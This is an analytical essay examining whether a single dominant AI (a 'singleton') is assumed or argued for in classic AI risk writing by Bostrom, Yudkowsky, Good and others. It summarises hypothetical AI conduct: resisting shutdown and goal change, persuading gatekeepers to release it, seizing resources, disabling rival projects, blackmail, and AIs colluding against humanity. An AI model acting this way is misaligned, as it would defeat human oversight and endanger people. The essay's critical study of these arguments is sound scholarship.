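# The singleton in classic superintelligence arguments: premise or conclusion?

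## What a singleton is and how the classic argument runs

In writing about the long-term future and artificial intelligence, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the notion in informal remarks in 2002, taking the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The best-known arguments that advanced AI could end in disaster involve one machine in that top position, with no rival able to check it and nobody able to undo what it does. Some authors argue that this situation would come about, and others assume it. The same author may do both within a few pages, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters most to a reader who expects the future to contain many powerful AIs.

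Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every domain of interest. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom counts it as complete only when the system vastly exceeds the combined intellectual capacity of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a medium one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The lead is how far ahead the front project is of the next one, measured in time.

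A decisive strategic advantage is a set of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have it without using it. The United States may have had something close to it between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power, but it did not take over the world. What counts as a decisive advantage also depends on the circumstances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be nowhere near enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

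The remaining terms concern what an AI would want. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses about such goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine could excel at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means, including survival, protection of their goals from alteration, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical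 theorems. Even that AI could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note published in a journal in 2006, gives the fullest account of the term. The agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, among which Bostrom includes taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were close enough to interfere. Two singletons could coexist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

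This definition does not require AI. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would also be one if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans.

Bostrom's strangest example is a moral code that requires its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts benefit from joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He also counts a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures have independently arrived at the same basic values. In both worlds, the "agency" is the shared values together with everyone who holds them, and nobody at the top gives orders.

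A singleton could also contain a wide variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy by vote. Even a machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaves people alone, and that might even make the society under it more diverse where that served its goals.

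In his account, all these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and his 2014 book makes this the defining characteristic of a singleton. This is why he does not treat a singleton as a disaster by definition. A good one could stop arms races, or a scramble for space that used up the contested resources. But a singleton also concentrates risk, because if it goes wrong, there are no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, as there may be when a state goes wrong.

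Because the concept covers so many arrangements, it is easier to believe that a singleton will eventually form, but that belief implies less about machines. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. Someone could agree with him only because they expect treaties and surveillance to produce one, and give no credence to a machine takeover.

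### Four things that travel under one name

Discussions of AI risk tend to treat the first superintelligence, the leading project, an AI singleton and a singleton of any kind as interchangeable, though they can be different things.

The first superintelligence is just the earliest machine of its kind. It may never dominate anything if its operators manage to keep it confined or if a second one arrives a week later.

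The leading project is a group of people with hardware and a budget, such as a company, a state programme or conceivably a few individuals. The term "the project" is ambiguous, because the people who build something often don't decide what happens to it. Bostrom's example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists and engineers answered to the US military, the military to the government, and the government ultimately to an electorate of about one-tenth of the world's adults. If such a project wins the race and its AI follows instructions, people end up in charge.

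An AI singleton has an AI agent at the top, which must prevail over its own makers as well as everyone else's projects. Bostrom has this case in mind when he discusses the powers of a "superintelligent singleton", an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can settle global policy alone. Singletons in general also include a global republic, dictatorship or moral code, and could form without any superintelligence.

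In *Superintelligence*, the holder of the decisive strategic advantage shifts from a project to an AI system. In chapter 5, Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain this advantage. By the opening of chapter 8, the holder is "the first superintelligence". Bostrom connects the two in chapter 6, where he writes that the power lies more immediately with the system, which might assert itself against the project that made it. But that is an additional claim that needs its own support. Evidence about how far ahead one laboratory or country could get bears on whether some project wins, but it does not settle whether the project keeps control of what it has built.

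### The argument in six steps

At the start of chapter 8 Bostrom draws the threads together in three points: the advantage of the first mover, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The first of these packs in several claims that a critic could attack separately, so it helps to unpack it. The classic argument then runs:

1. Takeoff is fast relative to the lead.
2. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.
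3. It uses the advantage to form a singleton.
4. Its final goals are probably not ours.
5. It has reason to take all the resources it can reach.
6. The result is a permanent catastrophe.

Steps 1 and 2 describe a race, which Bostrom analyses by comparing plausible takeoff speeds with the gaps between rivals in past technology races. Step 3 is about what the winner does next. It is a separate step because an actor able to dominate can choose not to, as the American nuclear monopoly suggests.

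One problem with the argument is that "it" can refer to different things in different steps. In step 2 the leader may well be a project full of people, but by step 4 it has to be an AI agent, because the two theses about goals are about what an artificial agent would want. If the winner is a government with an obedient machine, step 4 no longer applies in its current form. The government's aims might still be terrible, but the case for thinking so would have to come from politics and history.

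Step 4 also claims more than the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. Bostrom notes in the 2012 paper that the thesis does not make every combination of intelligence and goal easy to build in practice. The "probably" in step 4 comes from a claim about engineering. A programmer can easily write code that measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but has no comparable way to measure human flourishing. A team in a hurry to get its AI working would therefore tend to choose the simple, meaningless goal.

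Bales and colleagues relay an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain the goals of future systems, so facts about all possible goals may be true but irrelevant. This seems right as a criticism of anyone who bases step 4 on orthogonality alone, but it leaves open whether those constraints would make the goals safe. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon allow that orthogonality may hold for skill at finding means to given ends. But they maintain that a machine would need a richer intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such a machine would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change in their goals.

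Step 5 connects strange goals to harm, which doesn't require hostility toward people. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi could compute more of them with more matter and energy. Human bodies are made of usable atoms, and people depend for their survival on resources the machine could use. People might also try to switch it off, which makes them a potential threat.

The word "permanent" in step 6 is important because Bostrom is concerned with existential catastrophe, which means the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or some other permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In this version of the argument, much of the permanence comes from step 3. A singleton can by definition defeat threats to its supremacy, and an agent with a goal has reason to stop others from changing that goal, so no one gets a later chance to correct the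 mistake.

Bostrom hedges nearly all of this. In his summary, the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike those of humans, and "would likely" have reason to acquire resources without limit. He concludes from these claims that humanity could easily become extinct, but adds that the reasoning has loose ends.

Later restatements do not always keep the first three steps. An undated argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, has no race and no singleton among its premises. It replaces them with the premise, labelled "Superpower", that a seed superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. This version is shorter but assumes nearly as much, because control over every resource and person on Earth is close to what a singleton is. The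 map places the book's chapter on decisive strategic advantage elsewhere, among the reasons for thinking superintelligence a serious possibility.

Bales and colleagues depart further from the original argument. They organise the case around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such systems. None of these questions refers to a singleton. They describe superhuman ability as one route to power, along with two others. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable AIs could seize power together if they cooperated. People might also hand over control voluntarily, as when a military lets AI run its drones. Neither of these two routes requires a single machine to get ahead of everyone else. At least some of the worry has therefore been restated without that requirement, which makes it important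 to know what the singleton contributed to the original argument.

### Supposing, asserting and deriving

Whether the singleton is a premise or a conclusion depends on how a given passage uses it. Consider the claim that a train will be late. A wedding guest who says, "Suppose the train is late. Who could pick us up?" stipulates the lateness to explore what follows, without claiming that it will happen. "The train will be late," with no reason given, is a bare assertion. "If the train is late, we'll miss the ceremony" uses the claim as the antecedent of a conditional, which can be true even if the train is on time. "There is snow on the line, and this service always runs late in snow, so the train will be late" derives the claim from two reasons.

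All four occur in *Superintelligence*, for the singleton or for claims close to it:

- In the preface Bostrom asserts that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it exists, would prevent humans from replacing it or changing its preferences.
- In chapter 6 he stipulates a machine superintelligence that wants to seize power in a world where it has no peers yet, and then describes how it might go about it.
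- In chapter 8 he writes that if a system with a decisive strategic advantage misbehaves, the damage can easily amount to an existential catastrophe, which is a conditional.
- At the end of chapter 5 he derives a conclusion: a power with superintelligence and a large enough strategic advantage has an increased likelihood of actually using it to form a singleton.

Each of these is reasonable in its place. An author can assert something without support in a preface and defend it in later chapters, and a scenario needs starting assumptions. But a reader may later mistakenly remember the machine without peers as something the author had shown. Even the claim derived in chapter 5 is narrower than readers may remember, because it takes the strategic advantage as given. It supports step 3 if step 2 is assumed, but it adds no support for step 2.

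The role matters because a derivation makes its conclusion only as probable as the steps behind it. For the six-step argument, the probability that every step holds is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is 0.9. The product is then about 0.53. At 0.8 each, which most people would still call "likely", it is about 0.26. A conditional is different, because being sure of it is no evidence that its condition will be met. Someone could be 99 per cent sure that an AI singleton with alien goals would be a catastrophe, and still think it very unlikely that there will ever be one.

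Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make the outcome look less likely than it is. The product is the probability of reaching the outcome by this particular route, so it is only a lower limit on the outcome's total probability. A leader might gain a decisive advantage after a slow takeoff, and a permanent catastrophe might happen with no leader at all. Bales and colleagues advise reading arguments in this area as attempts to show that a conclusion is plausible, rather than very probable or proven. On that reading, a doubtful step weakens the classic argument without refuting its conclusion, and the conclusion has to be tested again with the singleton removed from the argument.

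## Early and popular texts that start from a single AI

The most familiar picture of dangerous AI is a single uncontrolled machine that nothing else in the world can match. This picture is older than the six-step argument. Some of the writers who spread it were forecasting, some were specifying a machine they hoped to build, and some only wanted to make a point about goals. The single machine's role therefore differs between texts, and is usually clear from the wording.

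### The first in a series

Most later authors start from a paragraph by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make.

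Good's argument doesn't require the first ultraintelligent machine to be the only one. "First" marks the point at which machines can take over the designing. Every step of his reasoning would still hold if ten laboratories switched on ultraintelligent machines in the same month. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had used the plural, expecting people to hand over all the problems of science and technology "to machines". He thought that whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

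The 1965 paper raises control in a proviso at the end of its famous sentence, which says the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit the proviso, as in organism.earth's collection of Good's sayings. The proviso concerns a machine and its makers, and doesn't mention rival machines. Good also recommended building the machine, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Judging by its section headings, much of the rest is about meaning, recall and assemblies of brain cells.

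Good's paragraph is about machines that design other machines, but later retellings describe machines that improve themselves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit Good with the idea that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter. Machines that design other machines could be many agents with different goals, whereas readers naturally think of a machine that rewrites itself as one agent throughout. The retellings therefore make a lone AI the obvious thing to picture, without any argument that there would be only one.

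### A machine to design for

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), tried to work out how to build an AI that would reliably benefit people. He noted that futurists disagree about what "Friendly" behaviour is partly because they picture AIs in different jobs. One imagines an AI of human ability running a city's traffic system, while another imagines a superintelligence acting as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. He answered that a perfectly Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing in either position. Near the end, he described a "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network, in a few pages.

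In 2001, then, Yudkowsky treated the guardian AI as one possible future that a good design should be able to handle. He called it "conservative" to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI, and he ruled out safety measures that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because these would fail in the long run. In 2008 he wrote that absolute power is a conservative engineering assumption, because an AI that would hurt you if it had magical abilities is wrongly designed whether or not it ever gets them. Designers can make this assumption without predicting that an AI will gain such power.

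His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that such a machine should do, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He took a very powerful AI as given and considered what goal to give it. That is legitimate in a specification, because choosing one machine's goals doesn't require forecasting how many others there will be.

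Designing for the most powerful case exposes designs that become dangerous when one machine has too much power, but it may miss failures that arise from interactions between machines. Two military systems might each behave well alone and still escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. An engineer who had considered only a single machine would have no reason to look for this problem.

### What the paperclips show

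Bostrom (2003) made a more direct claim about rivals. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and wrote that "quite possibly, it would be unrivalled". He meant that it could bring about almost any outcome and thwart any attempt to keep it from its top goal. It could kill all other agents, persuade them to behave differently or block their interference. This is close to the definition of a singleton he gave two years later.

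Bostrom's two reasons were that the machine would be better at planning and that it could develop new technologies, including weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". He also argued that even a machine on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. He cited what he called preliminary experimental evidence from Yudkowsky, who had played the confined AI in conversations with human gatekeepers.

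Both reasons compare the superintelligence with human beings. A second superintelligence would also plan well and could also develop weapons, so neither reason shows that the first would remain unrivalled once another existed. The argument lacks a premise about time. Bostrom's statement that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years could supply one, since a competitor a month behind would then arrive too late. But he uses this point to warn against extrapolating from past technologies, and never to compare the first superintelligence with the next one.

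By contrast, another remark in the same list is that artificial minds could soon exist in great numbers because software is easy to copy, although efficiency might favour putting all the computing power into a single intellect. Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons stated the missing premise as a condition. It said that a singleton is a plausible outcome if one agency has gained a decisive lead, because that agency could then stop others from catching up. The 2003 claim is hedged and only partly supported, which is fair for a paper that Bostrom himself described as a "cartoonish sketch".

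The same paper introduced the paperclip maximizer, now the best-known example in the field, which appears twice. Bostrom first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have human motives. He writes that it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and to resist any attempt to change that goal. The catastrophe comes only three sections later, when a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in the goal system and the machine starts turning the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. Between the two passages, Bostrom says that the first superintelligence might be unrivalled. He qualifies that claim with "quite possibly", but the second passage drops the qualification and assumes that nothing stops the machine.

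That passage stipulates that there is only one AI. The story shows that a harmless-sounding goal can be catastrophic when the agent pursuing it has unopposed power. This was worth showing because many people assume that a machine is dangerous only if it hates us or has some other sinister purpose. An online entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), explains that the example was chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips have little of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning wars.

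The same lesson follows from goals other than making paperclips. Two years before Bostrom's paper, Yudkowsky mentioned a sceptic's scenario in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a similar case, and another in which an AI measures human happiness by counting smiles and so rearranges everyone's face.

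These variants all change the AI's goal but keep its power at the maximum, so they suggest that the result holds for many goals but give no evidence about what happens when the AI has less power. A paperclip machine with only an office manager's authority would order too much stationery until someone cancelled the account. If it instead faced a similarly capable rival built to make staples, the outcome would depend on which of them was stronger and whether they could make a deal.

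The paperclip story also can't show how likely unopposed power is, because that depends on facts about how people develop AI, which the story leaves out. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, discusses some of these facts, drawing on a paper by Bostrom about openness. If everyone has access to the same algorithms, hardware may become the main limit. Low hardware requirements could then lead to many AIs, while very high ones might restrict the field to a few wealthy organisations. Sotala thought supercomputing resources were a more plausible bottleneck than huge datasets, because a general intelligence would have to learn from much less data than machine learning required at the time.

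A defender can reply that thought experiments are supposed to leave things out. A physics teacher who asks how fast a sledge slides down a frictionless hill knows that real hills have friction, but ignores it to isolate the effect of gravity. On this view, Bostrom can likewise hold an AI's power at its maximum to see what difference its goal makes, and a critic who objects that real AIs will have rivals has misunderstood the exercise.

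This defence works if the story is read as being about goals. But the teacher can't use her answer to predict where the sledge will stop on real snow, and the paperclip story can't be used as a forecast either. Isolating one variable also works less well when the variables interact. Friction slows a sledge without changing gravity, but a rival might change what a paperclip machine has reason to do, for instance by making it worthwhile for the machine to keep a promise.

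The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro did not assume a single AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). As Bostrom summarises it, all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's opening example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines to copy itself. Bostrom, whose instrumental convergence thesis develops the same thought, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, whereas filing a tax return helps people with very different goals stay out of trouble without anyone feeling an urge to do it.

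Omohundro's argument is about one agent at a time, but it applies to every agent of the kind he describes. In a world with a thousand such AIs, each would have a reason to acquire resources. The argument therefore explains why an AI would have a motive to seize power, but leaves open whether any AI would get the opportunity.

### The first mover

Yudkowsky (2008) did argue that one AI could get the opportunity, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. When he circulated the chapter, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people who linked to the 2001 document to link to the chapter instead.

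A first-mover effect, in his sense, is a situation where the outcome for Earth-originating intelligent life depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches some key threshold of intelligence. He reaches it like this:

1. An AI that improves itself may reach "criticality", a term from nuclear physics for the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. Its intelligence could then jump sharply.
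2. A mind much faster than ours could soon acquire "rapid infrastructure", meaning quick and large-scale means of acting on the physical world. His example is molecular nanotechnology, which an AI might develop by solving protein folding and ordering custom molecules from laboratories.
3. From then on, events happen on the AI's timescale, and it could rearrange the solar system unopposed.
4. If the first AI past the threshold is unfriendly, it can therefore wipe out humanity. If it is Friendly, it can stop a hostile AI from arising or from doing harm.
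5. So someone has to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky estimated that the second step would come about a week after the AI could solve protein folding. To a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, that week would feel like more than 19,000 years. He acknowledged how speculative this was and described the scenario as only something he was thinking of.

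He also gave three versions of the effect, each with its own threshold. In one, the AI goes from criticality to superintelligence within weeks, and AI projects are so sparse that no other reaches criticality before the first can overcome all opposition. In another, two AIs are almost equally advanced, but one gets nanotechnology six hours earlier and uses it to disable the other's research. In the last, the first AI to absorb the Internet shuts all other AIs out of it, and then holds back rival projects through economic domination, blackmail or manipulation.

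These are arguments because each gives conditions that must hold for the first AI to prevail, and a critic can challenge those conditions. The first version requires that there be few competitors. The second allows close competitors, but six hours is enough only if the leader can find and disable the rival's work in that time. The third requires a resource that one AI can take and then defend. The chapter presents these as ways the effect could occur, and the case for expecting any of them depends largely on the sharp jump in step 1.

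Yudkowsky then compares humans with other apes. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, he writes, yet *Homo sapiens* ended up with all the technology because it got there a little earlier. Biologists are still working out the order in which our ancestors crossed the thresholds of speech, technology and abstract thought. He concludes that our species is a first mover "beyond the shadow of a contender".

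The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that a small difference between minds can lead to an enormous difference in power, so nobody can dismiss the first-mover effect as impossible in principle. It is much weaker as evidence about AI projects, because a laboratory that falls behind can read its rivals' papers, hire away their engineers and buy their tools, which chimpanzees could not do with humans.

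The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised another difficulty in a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, which makes a similar comparison with other animals. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group, quotes his point that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Citing only the increase that did bring such a gain makes the link between intelligence and power look closer than it is. A defender could answer that we should expect this pattern if the power comes from crossing a threshold. But then the comparison only helps someone who already has reason to think that AI has such a threshold too.

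The comparison also fits a single AI poorly because its winner is a whole species. *Homo sapiens* consists of billions of individuals who compete, trade and fight with one another, and no single human had to defeat all the others before people could dominate chimpanzees. Taken at face value, the history of the apes suggests that AIs as a group might come to dominate humans as a group. That is alarming, but it differs from the claim about whichever mind reaches superintelligence first. For the lone AI, the comparison is only an analogy, so the argument has to rest on the three versions.

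Yudkowsky also had a reason to plan around a first mover without being sure there would be one. He assigned most of the probability to sharp jumps in intelligence, though he admitted that he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory. He reasoned that a strategy designed for slow-growing AIs would fail catastrophically if a jump came, whereas if none came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly and the earlier technical work would still be useful. In this argument, the single AI is a planning assumption, like the absolute power in his 2001 design case. The assumption is sensible as advice about safety research, but less obviously harmless as advice to a company or a government, because anyone convinced that the first AI decides everything has a strong reason to hurry.

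### Anyone, or everyone at once

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, brought the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a single superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would be enough to kill everyone, whoever builds it. The argument doesn't require the builder to have a lead over its competitors, and it still applies if several of them succeed in the same week. The fictional story in the middle of the book nevertheless follows one AI, called Sable.

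In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism posted in 2022, Yudkowsky rejected the hope that several superintelligences would hold each other in check. He argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would make a deal with each other and leave humanity out, because people would be unable to take part in that kind of agreement. History offers some support, since the rival powers that suppressed the Boxer Uprising in China in 1900 marched on Beijing together. But the argument replaces the single AI with an alliance of AIs, which have to be able to trust one another and to prefer a deal that excludes us. Showing that one AI could outpace all the others would not establish either condition.

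The book's claim that humanity gets no second chance does not require a singleton, because extinction is permanent whether one AI causes it or fifty do. Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is broadly favourable, contrasts this situation with space missions. If a landing fails, a space agency can try again after a few years and for hundreds of millions of dollars, but on the book's argument a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth.

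Another response objected to how absolute the book's title is. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a way to build superintelligence that might not end in disaster. The post did not claim that this was likely, only that the possibility was enough to contradict the book. One reader found this pedantic. If someone warns that a major nuclear power would kill more than a billion people by launching most of its missiles, the reader said, pointing out that it could fire them all into the ocean does not answer the warning.

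The reader is probably right about what the title means, but the milder reading creates a problem for the book. If the claim is about what would normally happen, it depends on circumstances, including whether capable and well-behaved AIs already exist when the dangerous one appears, so the number of AIs matters again.

People who expect many AIs often start from an assumption too. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, points out that anyone who expects today's wealth to still matter after superintelligence arrives is already assuming many independent AIs that trade peacefully under human laws and property rights. Under a singleton, only the alignment its makers gave it at creation would matter. Beren also distinguishes a small oligopoly of competing AIs from a world with almost infinitely many, so very different futures remain possible even without a singleton.

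| Text | Role of the single AI | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The first of a series, with no claim about rivals | None needed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004 | Stipulated, as a case to design for | A design that is only safe while the AI is weak is a bad design |
| Bostrom, 2003, on the first superintelligence | Asserted as "quite possibly" unrivalled | Better planning and new technologies |
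| Bostrom, 2003, on paperclips | Stipulated | None needed for a point about goals |
| Omohundro, 2008 | One example of a type, since the argument covers all advanced AIs | None needed |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Derived, if certain conditions hold | A sharp jump in intelligence, rapid infrastructure and rivals who cannot respond in time, with apes as an analogy |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Condition of an "if" claim, which one AI or several could meet | Any superintelligence built with present techniques would be enough |

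## How Bostrom's Superintelligence derives one dominant power

Yudkowsky's first-mover argument needed a sharp jump in intelligence and rivals too far behind to respond. Bostrom treats these separately in his 2014 book. In chapter 4 he asks how fast a machine would pass from human level to superintelligence, and in chapter 5 he asks whether that speed would put one project far enough ahead to dictate the future. His answer to the second question becomes the first of three premises in chapter 8, where he argues that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. His argument is more detailed than those in the earlier texts, and he states enough of his assumptions that a reader can check what supports each step.

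### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom starts on page 65 with a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness, so a highly recalcitrant system improves only a little for a given effort. Bostrom uses a jigsaw puzzle to show how recalcitrance can change during a task. The puzzle is easy at first, because the corners and edges are simple to find, then gets harder, and becomes easy again near the end, when there are few places left to try.

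Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement in intelligence as design effort divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements. He calls this expression "merely qualitative" because it doesn't specify how to measure intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. He also notes that we could calculate recalcitrance if we knew the effort and the resulting rate of improvement. This makes the fraction closer to a definition than to a law of nature, and it can't predict a fast takeoff by itself. It does show that a fast takeoff could come from falling recalcitrance or rising effort.

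Bostrom expects the difficulty to stay high for routes that don't involve machines. Better diets and schooling bring shrinking returns, and anyone who selects embryos for intelligence has to wait for the children to grow up. For machines, he gives several reasons why the difficulty might be low right around human level:

- The programmers may have been missing one key insight, so that the AI jumps well past human level once they find it.
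- An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.
- A program that runs on a personal computer could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, though one that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up.

The second reason holds only if the AI reaches human level without having already absorbed all that text. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text from the start, so they have much less unread text left to learn from.

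Bostrom expects the effort put into improving the system to rise in two phases. At first, people do most of the work, and a promising system attracts more money and researchers. The second phase begins at the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than its project and the rest of the world combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability also adds to the effort going into the next improvement.

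Much of the argument depends on the crossover, which readers questioned early on. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In her post on the previous chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, she objected that rising effort falls far short of one project rivalling the whole world's input, and that Bostrom never quantifies where the crossover would be.

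Bostrom is more confident about takeoff speed early in chapter 4 than at the end. On page 65 he writes that a takeoff, if it occurs, "will likely be explosive". On page 77 he concludes that a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely but that a slow one "cannot be excluded". The chapter therefore doesn't establish that a takeoff would be fast, and the difference between fast and medium is crucial in chapter 5.

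### Doubling in 18 months, then in 7.5

In Box 4, on pages 75 to 77, Bostrom puts numbers into the fraction. He begins with a case where recalcitrance is constant, the AI does all the work on itself, and it applies all its intelligence to that work. Effort then equals intelligence, and the fraction becomes

dI/dt = I / k

where I is intelligence, t is time and k is the constant recalcitrance. The solution is ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

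His other case is more dramatic. Suppose that before the crossover people put in a constant effort c, and that this doubles the system's capability every 18 months. Bostrom chose this rate because it roughly matches the historical growth of computing power per dollar, known as Moore's law, combined with advances in software. A constant effort can produce steady doubling only if each improvement makes the next one easier, so recalcitrance has to fall in inverse proportion to capability. This gives

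dI/dt = c × I

Bostrom then lets recalcitrance keep falling in the same way once the system contributes to its own design. At the crossover the system's effort equals everyone else's, so the total is twice what it was. From there on,

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

If the effort doubled at the crossover and then stayed constant, the next doubling of capability would take nine months. It takes 7.5 months instead because the system's own share keeps growing. In the equation, the next three doublings take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Just short of 18 months after the crossover, the system is a thousand times as capable as at the crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity.

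No real system becomes infinitely capable, and Bostrom says the pattern would break down near the physical limits to information processing, if not sooner. He presents both cases as illustrations. He claims that the feedback around the crossover tends strongly to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. The 18-month figure depends on the assumed doubling time and on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier, so it is not a forecast.

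### From speed to a gap

Chapter 4 tracks only the capability of the most advanced system at any given time, which doesn't show whether other systems are close to it. Ten projects could take off explosively in the same week, and none would dominate the others merely because it was growing fast. Bostrom therefore compares the length of the takeoff with the time between projects. The first project will complete its takeoff before the next one begins only if the takeoff is shorter than the gap between them.

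His first attempt at the comparison, on page 78, has three parts:

- After a fast takeoff, which here means hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly have finished before any other had started.
- With a takeoff of medium speed, there might or might not be several projects taking off at once.
- In a slow takeoff, over many years or decades, several projects could go through it together, with none of them ever far enough ahead to have an overwhelming lead.

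The comparison requires an estimate of how far apart rivals tend to be, so Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important for military or symbolic reasons (Box 5, pp. 80–82).

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
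| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Three are longer than a one-year medium takeoff and three are shorter, so Bostrom's uncertainty about the medium case fits his data well.

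Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and the lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but the 36-month lag fits a test in 1955, which he calls the first "true" one in an endnote. For the missiles, he counts from deployment. He admits in another endnote that such gaps are often "somewhat arbitrary". Even so, only very different definitions would turn a typical lag into a few days or several decades.

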